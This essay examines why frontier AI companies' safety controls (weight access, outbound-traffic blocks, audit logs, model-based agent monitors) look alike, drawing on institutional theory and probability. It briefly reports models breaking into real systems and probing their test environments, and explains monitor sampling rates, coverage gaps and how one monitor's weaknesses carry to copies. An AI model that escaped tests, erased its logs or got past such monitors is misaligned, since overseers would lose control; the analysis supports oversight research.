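# Why AI companies' safety controls resemble one another: regulation, engineering need, imitation or chance

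## The controls, and what it means for them to be similar

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the current highest level of capability, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compete and keep much of their engineering secret, yet the internal controls they describe in public look alike. They log what people and models do on their systems, and they run automated monitors over what their models do. They also restrict who and what can access model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

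The controls may be similar because legislators asked every company for the same thing, because engineers met the same problem and solved it the same way, or because one company copied another. Much of the similarity comes from ordinary computer security, which banks and hospitals practise too. The newer controls concern AI agents, which are models that work through a task on their own by running commands and calling other software. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agents developers use in-house may run with fewer guardrails than the public versions, while having access to model weights, production code and the means to launch training runs.

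### One request for a weight file

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a new model gives odd answers, and partway through, the agent tries to open the file that holds the model's weights.

Access control acts first, through rules and mechanisms that determine which people, programs or models may reach a resource. For human employees, the checks are standard corporate security, applied strictly. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview lists the checks that protect the model's weights: an access request must come from a company-managed device and an approved network location, the employee must log in with a hardware key, a second employee must approve the request, and a privileged cloud session expires after an hour unless the user authenticates again.

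An agent acts through credentials, the API keys and tokens that other systems accept, rather than by touching a hardware key. If it holds the researcher's credentials, it can do whatever the access rules allow the researcher to do. So the AI-specific form of access control gives the agent its own permissions, no wider than the task needs. Charnock and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A company can restrict the agent's tools for each task, or it can check each action when the agent proposes it. Google describes a policy engine that takes the second approach. It compares a proposed action with predefined rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. In the weight-file case, such an engine might hold the request until the researcher approves it.

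An agent may also run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can access even if it oversteps its permissions. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic sandboxes only some of its internal agents, while OpenAI requires isolation for any workload that executes model-written code.

Even if the agent opens the file, it still has to get the contents out. An outbound-traffic block is a network rule that stops data from leaving a system unless someone has allowed the destination. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This was part of a security drive that began in April and also cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, because weights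 run to terabytes and a slow copy is easier to notice.

The system should record the request in an audit log, whether it grants or refuses it. An audit log is a protected record of who or what did which action on a system, and when. In an ordinary operating system, an entry might give an account name, a file, a time and an outcome. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains that such systems protect the log with strict file permissions and append-only settings, which let a program add lines but not rewrite old ones.

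That entry explains very little when the account belongs to an agent. The researcher may have asked for the file, a web page the agent read may have contained an instruction to fetch it, or the agent may have decided to fetch it by itself. An investigator needs the agent's transcript to find out which. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* lists what an agent's log should hold, including incoming messages, prompt construction, tool calls, permission checks, credential use and network requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes reasoning traces, which show how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. The log also has to identify which copy of an agent acted. If forty copies are running, an entry that names only the type of agent can't show this,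 which is why *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for a separate identity for every instance.

An agent that can write files may be able to alter its own log, because the log is also a file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the danger that an attacker takes over an agent and then erases the evidence. The remedies are append-only storage, records chained together by cryptographic hashes so that a deletion shows, and an outside ledger that anchors the chain. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, most agents lack these protections and write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Full transcripts can also contain the whole task, the reasoning and people's personal data, which makes the log worth stealing, so it needs its own access control.

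Monitoring means examining activity, live or afterwards, to find misuse or unwanted model behaviour and alert someone. In its ordinary form, a company gathers logs in one place and runs anomaly detection over them. An account that opened a weight file for the first time would stand out, and the alert would normally go to security staff.

The AI-specific version uses one model to review another. As of April, Anthropic used two monitors built on its Claude Opus 4.6 model to check the work of its internal agents. The first checks the agents' output, including their reasoning. It covers all output from the most common agent scaffolds (the software that wraps a model and gives it tools) and a 5% sample of other output that shows signs of tool use. The second also checks the prompts. It covers 25% of exchanges from the common scaffolds in which the agent calls a tool to act, 0.2% of other internal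 traffic with signs of tool use, 0.02% of everything, and whatever the first monitor has flagged. Filters then discard common false alarms, a summarising tool ranks what is left, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week.

So a researcher learns of the weight-file request through this route only after the event. This kind of monitoring is useful for spotting a pattern of bad behaviour, but poor for stopping a theft. The word "monitoring" also covers the live classifier that Anthropic built for its testing environments after its models broke into real computer systems during tests. When a model aggressively probes the edges of its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

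Charnock and colleagues break the quality of a monitor into coverage (whether the activity passes through it at all), accuracy (whether it detects harm) and escalation (whether a flag reaches the right reviewer in time). Coverage is easy to overlook. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, from the company's own disclosures, that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms for eleven months, until April 2026. Some 50,000 people could use those platforms. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. An outsider comparing documents would have credited Anthropic with both controls. This kind of gap between the control an organisation describes and what it does is called decoupling, and any comparison built on documents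 can miss it.

### Where companies describe their controls

Most comparisons start from safety frameworks, the documents in which companies publish how they will test for severe risks and which safeguards they will apply. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. A typical framework names a capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and commits the company to stronger security and stricter release conditions once a model has it.

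METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more have since joined them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Some of these are not usually considered frontier companies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most such risk management as still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to write parts of it into law. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe in it how they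 secure unreleased model weights.

Frameworks are better evidence on some controls than on others. METR sorts their contents into nine elements, which include weight security but have no separate heading for audit logs or the monitoring of internal agents. Details of those two controls appear in risk reports and accounts of incidents, which fewer companies publish. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) assembles a typical set of internal controls from public Anthropic and OpenAI material and recent research, and fills the gaps with modelling assumptions, with the warning that the set is not a claim that every developer has every measure. Outside inspection is rarer still. The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) helps because a single assessor examined the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

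### Four levels of similarity

All the big labs restrict access to their weights, but knowing this gives almost no information about how similar their controls are. Two control programmes can match at four levels, each more demanding than the one before.

Two companies' controls can be similar at four levels, from loosest to most exact. They can share a heading, such as access control or weight security. They can share a purpose, such as preventing theft by outsiders. They can share a mechanism, meaning the device or procedure that carries out the control. Finally, they can share exact parameters, such as how long each company keeps its logs, what fraction of transcripts it samples, or which threshold triggers the control.

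Anthropic and Amazon make a good pair for weight access, with Amazon's side taken from the passages of its framework that METR quotes.

| Level | Anthropic | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Security of model weights | Security of model weights |
| Purpose | Stop theft of the weights | Stop unauthorised access to the weights |
| Mechanism | A second employee approves the request | The user must belong to a designated permission group |
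| Parameter | One extra approver; privileged sessions last an hour | No approver and no time limit mentioned |

The first two rows match. The third differs. An attacker who takes over the account and device of one Amazon engineer in the right group has passed the group test, whereas at Anthropic a colleague still has to approve. The difference is only partial, because both companies also require hardware tokens and company-managed devices. The last row is weak evidence of a difference, because Amazon may well have a time limit that those passages don't mention.

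Sometimes two companies' controls have the same purpose and nearly the same mechanism, but different triggers. Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave its sensitive environments. Microsoft's framework also mentions bandwidth limits around model weights, but as a likely requirement for models at its "critical" risk level, the highest of four.

The level matters because a match is more surprising when there were more ways to do the thing differently. Any organisation with valuable files will have access control, but nothing in engineering dictates a 5% sample over 4% or 7%, and Anthropic itself uses several rates for different kinds of traffic. If a second company turned out to use 5%, 25%, 0.2% and 0.02% for the same four categories, nobody would attribute the match to similar problems having similar solutions. A matching one-hour session limit would be less telling, since an hour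 is a common choice anyway. Unfortunately, companies publish parameters less than any other detail. Charnock and colleagues note that developers do not disclose what fraction of their internal agent activity they monitor, and Anthropic's detailed sampling rates do not add up to one overall figure.

### Five explanations, and why the cause matters

Similar controls have five possible explanations. Shared pressure means that several companies adopt the same control because laws, government requests, customers or insurers call for it. Independent convergence means that companies facing the same problem reach the same solution separately. Imitation means that one company adopts a control because another has it. A common source means that several companies take the control from the same third party, such as a standard, a document or an adviser. Coincidence means that the match is no more frequent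 than the base rate predicts, where the base rate is the share of comparable organisations outside the group that have the same control. More than one explanation can apply to a single control. For example, its heading could come from a law and its mechanism from a competitor.

The reason companies' controls are similar affects how much the similarity should reassure anyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a control is as likely to be sound as unsound before anyone has studied it, and that a company's security team judges controls correctly seven times in ten. If one company studies the control and adopts it, the chance that it is sound rises to 70%. If three companies study it separately and all adopt it, the chance rises to about 93% (0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027)). If the second and third copied the first, the chance stays at 70%. Agreement under a legal requirement is similarly weak evidence,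 because it mostly reflects the judgement of whoever drafted the requirement.

Copying also spreads mistakes between companies. Anthropic let a METR staff member attack its agent monitors for three weeks, which revealed weaknesses the company had not known about. A rival that had copied the design would have copied those weaknesses too, probably without doing the testing that revealed them, and anyone who learned how to get past one company's monitor would find it easier to get past the other's. Suppliers can spread faults too. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened in a test environment run by an outside party, where internet access was open by mistake. Any other developer testing there under the same settings would have had the same vulnerability.

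Separate and copied agreement differ less sharply in practice than in the toy calculation. Security engineers read the same textbooks and move between the same employers, so teams that never consult each other can still make the same error, and the 93% figure is too high. Some copying also includes new testing, as when a company takes a rival's control, attacks it for a month and then keeps it.

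## What theories of organisations and invention predict

Sociologists, political scientists and biologists have studied why separate things come to look alike, and together they cover all five explanations. The sociologists mostly studied schools, hospitals and city governments, and suspected that pressure and copying made them similar. Researchers who study invention and evolution paid more attention to independent discovery and chance.

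### Pressure, copying and shared training

DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* that the state and the professions had replaced the market as the main cause of organisations becoming alike. An older explanation was that competition weeds out inefficient organisations. DiMaggio and Powell called the process of becoming alike "isomorphism". It happens within an "organisational field", meaning the producers of similar goods or services together with their suppliers, customers and regulators. The field around frontier developers would include the cloud companies that rent them computers, the businesses that buy their models, and evaluators such as METR.

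Coercive isomorphism comes from pressure by those an organisation depends on. A law is the clearest example, but a funder's displeasure can have the same effect. DiMaggio and Powell watched consultants at WNET, New York's public television station, after the Reagan administration cut the government funding it relied on. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, recounts that the station felt pressure to conform so as not to upset its critics in Washington. Law can also act indirectly. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, traced personnel practices in 52 organisations and found that the civil-rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary management look illegitimate, after which formal grievance procedures for non-union employees spread. So AI developers can face shared pressure to adopt a control even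 when no law names it.

Mimetic isomorphism is copying under uncertainty. An organisation that can't tell which methods work can save effort by copying one that looks successful, and the organisation being copied need not know or consent. DiMaggio and Powell give the example of Japan's government, which sent officials in the late nineteenth century to study the police in France and the postal system in Britain. AI developers face similar uncertainty because nobody has a long record showing which agent monitor catches a model that hides what it is doing, so it is tempting to copy a rival's published design.

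Normative isomorphism occurs when organisations become alike because their staff share a profession. People who took the same degrees, attend the same conferences and move between the same employers have similar ideas of how to do the job properly. These ideas usually have a common source, such as a textbook or a professional standard, but outsiders can mistake the similarity for independent convergence because each team may believe it worked out the answer itself.

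DiMaggio and Powell acknowledged that the three mechanisms are hard to separate in practice. They also proposed that organisations become more alike under certain conditions, including dependence on a few suppliers of resources, technical uncertainty, ambiguous goals and a heavily professional workforce. Frontier developers meet all of these conditions, so the theory predicts a lot of similarity among them. But it predicts this through all three mechanisms at once, so similarity alone is not evidence for any one of them over the others.

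### Adopting a structure for appearance

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many of an organisation's departments, programmes and written policies exist because society regards them as signs of a properly run organisation. Having them brings legitimacy, and with it money, staff and a better chance of survival, whether or not they improve the work. The usual explanation had been that they exist to coordinate the work.

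"Institutionalized Organizations" (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) calls the beliefs behind organisations' formal structures "myths". The beliefs may well be true, but people take them for granted without checking the results. For example, a company may commission an econometric analysis of its plans. Even if nobody reads or believes the analysis, it reassures investors, and managers can cite it as evidence of prudence if the plan fails. Similarly, a No Smoking sign protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. A safety framework could serve an AI company in the same way, even if every safeguard in it worked.

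When organisations adopt structures for legitimacy, they take on general rules that fit particular jobs badly. A government may require a curriculum that doesn't suit a school's pupils, for example. An organisation that checked closely whether its work matched its formal structure would mostly find inconsistencies. Meyer and Rowan's fourth proposition is that organisations deal with this by decoupling, which means letting daily work diverge from the formal structure. They hand the work to professionals and don't oversee it, keep goals vague, and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals, which count treatments and try to ignore cure rates.

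Meyer and Rowan also proposed that decoupled organisations try to minimise inspection, by their own managers as well as by outsiders. Accreditors and boards often cooperate, because accepting a credential is easier than examining the work behind it. None of this requires dishonesty. Meyer and Rowan thought that people in these organisations act in good faith and often work hard behind the scenes to make things run.

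Organisations in one industry should therefore look alike in formal structure but differ in what they do. Of the four levels of similarity, AI companies' controls would match in heading and purpose but differ in mechanism and parameters. The prediction does not apply equally to every organisation. Meyer and Rowan placed organisations along a range, from producers whose output customers can easily judge to bodies such as schools, whose output is hard to appraise. Weight security is near the schools' end of the range, because a year without a known theft may mean that the controls worked, that nobody tried, or that a theft went unnoticed.

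Tests can move a control towards the end of the range where controls are judged by results. Anthropic let METR attack its agent monitors and published its sampling rates, which a company that kept the monitors purely for show would be very unlikely to do. This is evidence against the ceremonial reading of this control at Anthropic, though companies also choose which controls to open to scrutiny. The silence about overall monitoring coverage that Charnock and colleagues noted fits Meyer and Rowan's account better, but it may also reflect a desire to withhold information from attackers.

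A gap between description and practice can also have more ordinary causes, such as error. The setting that switched off Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers on contractor traffic looks like a mistake, and a mistake gives the company no legitimacy to protect. A company's response once the gap is discovered helps to show whether it was an error, because a company that made an error has reason to fix it and search for others like it, while one that benefits from the gap has reason not to look.

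### Civil service reform in American cities

The best-known test of these ideas is Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker's 1983 paper *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, which traces civil service reform in 167 American cities between 1880 and 1935. In the nineteenth century, politicians commonly gave city jobs, such as clerk or policeman, to their supporters. The reform replaced this patronage with examinations and protection from political dismissal.

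Some states, such as New York and Massachusetts, required their cities to adopt civil service procedures. The reform spread quickly there, and a city's circumstances made little difference. In other states, cities could choose, and the reform took decades to spread. Tolbert and Zucker divided those decades into periods and checked how well a city's characteristics, such as its size and share of foreign-born residents, predicted adoption in each. They used these characteristics as signs of local need because patronage was a more contentious issue in large cities whose political machines relied on immigrant votes.

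The characteristics that indicated a city's need for the reform predicted which cities adopted it early. They predicted adoption less well in each later period, and eventually did not predict which of the remaining cities would adopt it. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the early cities adopted the reform to solve a problem, and the late ones because modern cities were by then expected to have it.

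If the same holds for AI companies, they may have adopted the same control for different reasons. The first company may have built it because it was running many agents across its clusters, while the tenth may have adopted it because the other nine had it.

However, cities' characteristics can become worse predictors of reform even if later adopters weren't seeking legitimacy. Once the cities with the worst patronage problems have reformed, the remaining cities are more alike, so differences between them predict less. A new outside requirement can have the same effect. In 1939, Congress made merit systems a condition for state and local staff who administered certain social security funds, so cities that adopted them after that date may have been complying with this requirement.

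Later research also suggests that local conditions mattered for longer. Ruhil (2003), in *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, analysed 252 cities from 1900 to 1940 and found that state and city factors largely determined when and where reform came. The city factors included size and the share of foreign-born residents, both of which Tolbert and Zucker had used. This seriously challenges the idea that local circumstances stopped mattering, but does not disprove it, since an effect estimated over the whole period could still have weakened during it.

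If cities adopted civil service reform to weaken immigrant political machines, immigrants should have lost city jobs afterwards. *The Representational Consequences of Municipal Civil Service Reform*, which uses records of municipal employees from 1850 to 1940, reports no evidence that they did. Irish immigrants in particular made substantial gains, concentrated in blue-collar jobs in small and medium-sized municipalities. A large immigrant population may therefore have predicted reform for some reason other than a need to weaken these machines, which would make it a poor measure of need. The number of agents a company uses internally could be a poor measure of its need for monitoring in the same way, and researchers would have only a dozen published frameworks to study instead of 167 cities.

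### Separate solutions to the same problem

Political scientists faced the same question when they noticed that countries were adopting similar policies. In his 1991 article *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?*, Colin Bennett argued that convergence means growing more alike over time, so two countries that have always had the same policy have not converged. Likewise, comparing AI safety frameworks at a single point in time can show that they are similar, but not whether they have converged.

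Bennett described four ways that contact across borders can make governments' policies more alike. Governments may copy one another, officials may share ideas in international networks, states may agree on common rules, or outside actors may push a policy on them. Bennett warned that similarity alone does not show that such contact was the cause, because similar conditions at home can also lead governments to similar policies.

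In their 2005 article *Causes and Conditions of Cross-National Policy Convergence*, Katharina Holzinger and Christoph Knill treated independent problem-solving as a separate cause of convergence. They compared it to people on a street opening their umbrellas when it starts to rain, without copying one another.

Their scheme pairs each cause of convergence with a stimulus and a response. In independent problem-solving, several governments respond separately but similarly to the same problem. In lesson-drawing, a government responds to a problem by adopting a model it found elsewhere. In emulation, the stimulus is the wish to conform, and the response is to copy whatever is already widespread.

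Copying and independent invention can both start from a real problem. Showing that a company badly needed an outbound-traffic block rules out emulation for its own sake, but not lesson-drawing. Distinguishing lesson-drawing from independent invention requires knowing where the company got the design.

### Chance in discovery and evolution

Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that such cases are the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two people or groups, 51 involved three, and two involved as many as nine.

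Merton went further and claimed that even discoveries with one discoverer are multiples in principle, meaning that someone else would have made them. Scientists often abandon a line of work when somebody else publishes the result, so the second discovery never appears in the record. Similarly, a team at an AI company may be halfway through designing a monitor when it reads a rival's report and adopts the published version. An outsider would count this as imitation, even though the team would have built a similar monitor anyway.

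If Merton was right, a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people want the answer. The psychologist Dean Simonton replied in *Multiple Discovery and Invention*, published in 1979, that a model based on chance reproduces much of the pattern. Suppose many people try to make a given discovery, and each has a small, separate chance of success. If the average number who succeed is μ, the probability that exactly *k* people succeed is given by the Poisson formula:

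P(*k*) = e^(−μ) μ^*k* / *k*!

Simonton had a collection of 579 multiple discoveries. Setting μ at 0.8 and spreading 579 cases according to the formula gives a close match:

| Number of separate discoverers | Cases in Simonton's collection | Cases the formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 449 | 435 |
| 3 | 104 | 116 |
| 4 | 18 | 23 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 1 |

With the same value of μ, about 45% of the possible discoveries would have no discoverer, 36% would have one, and only 19% would be multiples, so discovery would be far from inevitable. Two people can arrive at the same result even when most attempts fail, provided enough people are trying.

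In Simonton's model, many people work on the same problem, and chance only decides which of them succeed. This differs from coincidence in the sense of a match at the base rate. The model weakens the inference from "three companies found this separately" to "the problem forces everyone to this answer", but the companies may still have found it separately.

Biologists face the same difficulty in explaining why different animals have similar bodies. Dolphins are mammals and ichthyosaurs were reptiles, yet both evolved a streamlined shape from ancestors that walked on land. Biologists usually explain this as independent convergence, since a streamlined body meets less resistance in water. When the physical reason for a resemblance is less obvious, it is tempting to invent one.

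Tristan Stayton's 2008 paper *Is Convergence Surprising?* examined how much resemblance chance alone would produce. Stayton simulated evolution along family trees, with traits changing at random and no shared environment to push them in the same direction. Lineages that were not close relatives still came to resemble each other at measurable rates. This happened more often with many lineages and few traits to compare.

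Comparisons of AI companies often cover many pairs but few traits. Twelve published frameworks give 66 pairs, and their broad headings give very few traits to compare. Some pairs will therefore match closely whatever the companies' reasons were. The remedy is to compare more details and find out how common each one is elsewhere, which is the starting point for statistical tests.

### What each explanation predicts for AI developers

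The predictions below about timing draw on the civil service study, those about depth on Meyer and Rowan, and those about coincidence on Simonton and Stayton. Each prediction assumes that only one explanation is at work. In the last column, "pressure" means whatever led the companies to adopt the control, whether a law, a technical problem or a rival's example.

| Explanation | Who adopts first | How adoptions cluster in time | Which details match | How deep implementation goes | What happens when the pressure ends |
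|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pressure | Companies that the law covers, or that depend most on whoever is asking | Around a deadline, request or contract | Whatever the law or customer specifies | As deep as somebody checks | Companies weaken the control, unless removing it costs more than keeping it |
| Independent convergence | Companies with the most to lose or the most agents in use | As each company meets the problem; together if all meet it at once | Those that the problem dictates; arbitrary choices differ | Deep, including parts that nobody outside sees | The control stays while the technical problem lasts |
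| Imitation | A prominent company, then those unsure what to do | After the first company's control becomes known | Visible ones, including arbitrary choices and mistakes | Shallow if copied for show, deeper if the copier tests it | Followers change or drop the control after the leader does |
| Common source | Companies closest to the standard, document or adviser | After the source appears, with no company leading | The source's wording, categories and arbitrary choices | Deepest where the source gives detailed instructions | Companies change the control when the source changes |
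| Coincidence | No particular company | No more than among outside organisations | Common choices, at about the base rate | No consistent pattern | Each company goes its own way |

The last column is the hardest to use, because controls often remain in place after the original reason for them has gone. American cities rarely abolished civil service once they had it, whatever their reasons for adopting it. A company that has built hardware keys and approval steps into every engineer's working day may likewise keep them after a customer stops asking for them. So keeping a control is weak evidence that it is technically needed, but removing it promptly would be much stronger evidence that it had depended on pressure.

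Shared pressure and independent convergence both predict a burst of adoptions after a serious incident such as a break-in, because every company learns of the same weakness while governments and customers demand a fix. Timing alone therefore does not distinguish the two explanations. Companies that have the same weakness but face no such demand can help to separate them. If those companies also adopt the control, shared pressure does not explain all the adoptions.

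A matching arbitrary detail is evidence against independent convergence, but it is consistent with both imitation and a common source. Two companies that chose the same odd sampling rate may have copied one another or followed the same consultant. To tell which, a researcher would need an earlier document containing the same rate, or evidence of how the companies came by it. Headings such as access control are so common that a match between them can't distinguish even independent convergence from coincidence.

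Shallow implementation can also have either cause. A company may do the minimum that a law requires, or it may copy a respected rival's policy without the procedures that carry it out. The order in which companies adopt a control is therefore more useful for telling the causes apart than how thoroughly they implement it. Under shared pressure, companies should adopt the control when the requirement reaches them, even if no prominent rival has done so first.

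### Whether isomorphism can explain any similarity

Critics can fairly object that isomorphism fits every case. Theorists can call a similarity coercive if there is a law, mimetic if a rival had the control first, and normative if the engineers trained at the same universities. Every industry has laws, rivals and trained staff, so one of the three labels is always available. If practice turns out to differ, theorists can explain the difference as decoupling.

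Schneiberg and Clemens (2006), in *The Typical Tools for the Job*, observed that researchers had put less effort into distinguishing institutional mechanisms than into demonstrating associations. They added that some rival accounts may be impossible to distinguish empirically. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, describes a more basic confusion. Many researchers treated isomorphism, the similarity between organisations, as the cause of a practice's spread, although the original theory treated it as a possible result. Saying that a company adopted audit logs "because of isomorphism" therefore doesn't explain why its controls resemble those of other companies.

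Researchers can answer this objection by dropping the general label and testing the separate predictions in the table, each of which can fail. If a company introduced an outbound-traffic block before any rival had disclosed one, and before any law or customer asked for it, imitation and shared pressure would both become much less likely explanations of its decision. If the block also shared an unusual list of exceptions with a rival's, independent convergence would look doubtful too, and researchers would look for a common source.

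Meyer and Rowan's ceremonial account can fail in the same way. It would explain little if companies' daily practices resembled one another as closely as their documents do, and if the companies welcomed inspectors who could report failures. The test only works if the analyst decides beforehand what would count against each explanation, because with so few companies and so many of the parameters secret, it is easy to find an explanation that fits afterwards.

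## How to tell a shared cause from copying and from chance

Chance is the easiest of the five explanations to test, because a researcher can calculate how likely it is to produce a given match. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of large cloud software firms keep audit logs. The probability that twelve unconnected firms from that population all keep them is 0.95^12, or about 0.54. So a researcher who finds audit logs at all twelve companies on METR's list has learned almost nothing about why they have them.

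If only 30% of such firms had a different control, the probability that twelve unconnected firms all had it would be 0.3^12, or about 5 in 10 million, so coincidence would not be a reasonable explanation.

Rejecting coincidence still leaves four explanations. If the danger of weight theft alone gives each developer a 90% chance of adopting the control, and each decides independently, the probability that all twelve adopt it is 0.9^12, or about 0.28, without any law, copying or shared adviser. The tiny probability calculated from the base rate is evidence only that frontier developers differ from the firms that supplied that rate.

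The choice of those firms matters a lot. AI companies would look strikingly alike in almost every security measure when compared with all businesses that have a website, but they might look ordinary beside chip designers and banks, which also guard files worth stealing. The fair comparison is with organisations of similar size and with similarly valuable secrets, where security standards already raise the base rate. The survey also has to use the same level of detail as the comparison.

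Calculating the odds of a match only after finding it can make an accident look unlikely. If two companies' documents contain 200 unrelated details, each with a 1% chance of matching by accident, the chance of at least one accidental match is 87%. A researcher who finds one and reports it as a 1-in-100 event has made a basic error, which readers can't catch if they see only the match.

### Galton's problem

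The exponent of twelve is correct only if the twelve companies made their decisions independently. Anthropologists ran into trouble with the same assumption of independence in the nineteenth century. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Tylor wanted to make anthropology more rigorous. He had collected marriage and descent customs from 350 cultures, and he interpreted the pattern as a general sequence in which institutions shift from the mother's line to the father's as societies grow more complex.

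The statistician Francis Galton heard Tylor present the work, and the journal printed his comment as *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*. Galton objected that cultures may share a custom because one borrowed it from another, or because both inherited it from a common ancestor. Two neighbouring peoples with the same marriage rule might therefore not be independent pieces of evidence.

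The same correction applies to AI companies. If the twelve developers form only four independent lineages, meaning groups whose members got the control from the same place, the probability of a complete match is 0.3^4, or about 0.8%, roughly 15,000 times the earlier figure. A match on any single control is still unlikely, but a researcher who compares forty such controls has about a 28% chance of finding at least one complete match by luck.

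Survey statisticians have a formula for partly related cases. If *n* organisations resemble one another with correlation *d*, where 0 means no more alike than unrelated organisations and 1 means identical, they provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + *d*(*n* − 1)) independent ones. With twelve companies and a correlation of only 0.2, this gives 3.75, so even a weak correlation can make twelve companies equivalent to about four independent ones. The formula measures information about an average, so using the result as an exponent is a rough guide at best.

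The origin of each control has to be traced separately. Two companies may have the same audit logs because they rent computers from the same cloud provider, while their rules on who may see the weights come from security chiefs who have never met. Controls can also share an origin through staff. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so early similarities between those two companies shouldn't count as independent decisions unless someone can show that they were.

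Anthropologists can reduce the problem by choosing societies that are less closely related. George Murdock and Douglas White started from about 1,200 peoples, sorted them into roughly 200 clusters of closely related cultures, and drew a sample of 186 societies spread across the clusters. Researchers can't do this with frontier developers, because picking one company per lineage might leave only four. The alternative is to get more information from each pair of companies.

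### Matches on arbitrary details

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither explanation.

Suppose two companies each chose among ten equally good settings, and both chose the same one. If they chose independently, the probability of a match is 0.1. If one copied the other, the probability is higher, perhaps 0.9, since copiers sometimes change things. A match is then 9 times as likely if one company copied the other as it is if they chose independently. Three such matches, if they are independent of each other, are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 times as likely.

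The ratio has to be multiplied by the odds of copying before the matches were known. If those odds were 1 to 20, three matches raise them to about 36 to 1, a probability of 97%. But if all three settings are defaults in one commercial logging product, the three matches count as one, because each company made a single choice of product. The odds are then 9 to 20, a probability of about 31%, and the manufacturer's defaults are a more likely explanation than one company copying the other.

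The ten options are rarely equally popular. If half of all engineers would pick a one-hour session limit anyway, a match on one hour has a ratio of only 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. If the other nine options share the remaining half equally, a match on any of them has a ratio of about 16. So base rates matter for individual settings too, and a match on an unusual choice is much stronger evidence than a match on a popular one.

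Mismatches count as well. On the same assumptions, a mismatch has probability 0.1 under copying and 0.9 under independent choice, so each one cancels a match. A comparison that lists five shared details and omits five differences has no value as evidence. But companies adapt what they copy to their own systems. If a copier keeps only half of the arbitrary details, a match favours copying by a factor of 5, while a mismatch counts against it by a factor of only 1.8.

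Scholars who edit ancient texts have long reasoned this way. Manuscripts that agree on the correct wording may both be accurate, but those that share an error probably descend from a copy that contained it, because scribes can make many different errors and have little reason to make the same one. Editors discount errors that scribes commonly make on their own, such as skipping from one word to the same word two lines later.

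You can tell from some errors who copied whom. A stain on one page of a medieval manuscript of Epictetus's *Discourses*, now in Oxford's Bodleian Library, makes several words illegible. The other known manuscripts leave out those words or the passage around them. The stain explains these omissions, so the other manuscripts must descend from the Oxford one. Similar evidence in a security policy would be a reference to an appendix that only a rival's policy has, or a risk level numbered to fit another company's scale.

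Matching settings alone do little to distinguish copying from a common source. Both explanations make a match about equally likely, so the likelihood ratio between them stays close to 1 however many settings match. Proof that one company had no access to the other's design would favor a common source.

A rule that dictates a detail can also make companies look as if they copied one another. Suppose a law required companies to keep audit logs for exactly 400 days. Twelve companies with 400-day logs would look like blatant copying to anyone who hadn't read the law. Researchers should therefore read the relevant rules first and compare only the details that companies were free to decide.

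### Why the order of adoption misleads

If one company announces a control in March and another does so in May, the order of the announcements is only weak evidence that the second followed the first. The economist Charles Manski called the difficulty of making such inferences the "reflection problem" in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), a working paper that became a well-known journal article in 1993. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski 2006) explains the name with a person and a mirror image that move almost simultaneously. An observer who knew nothing of optics couldn't tell whether the image moved the person, the person moved the image, or something else moved both, and watching more people in front of more mirrors would not help.

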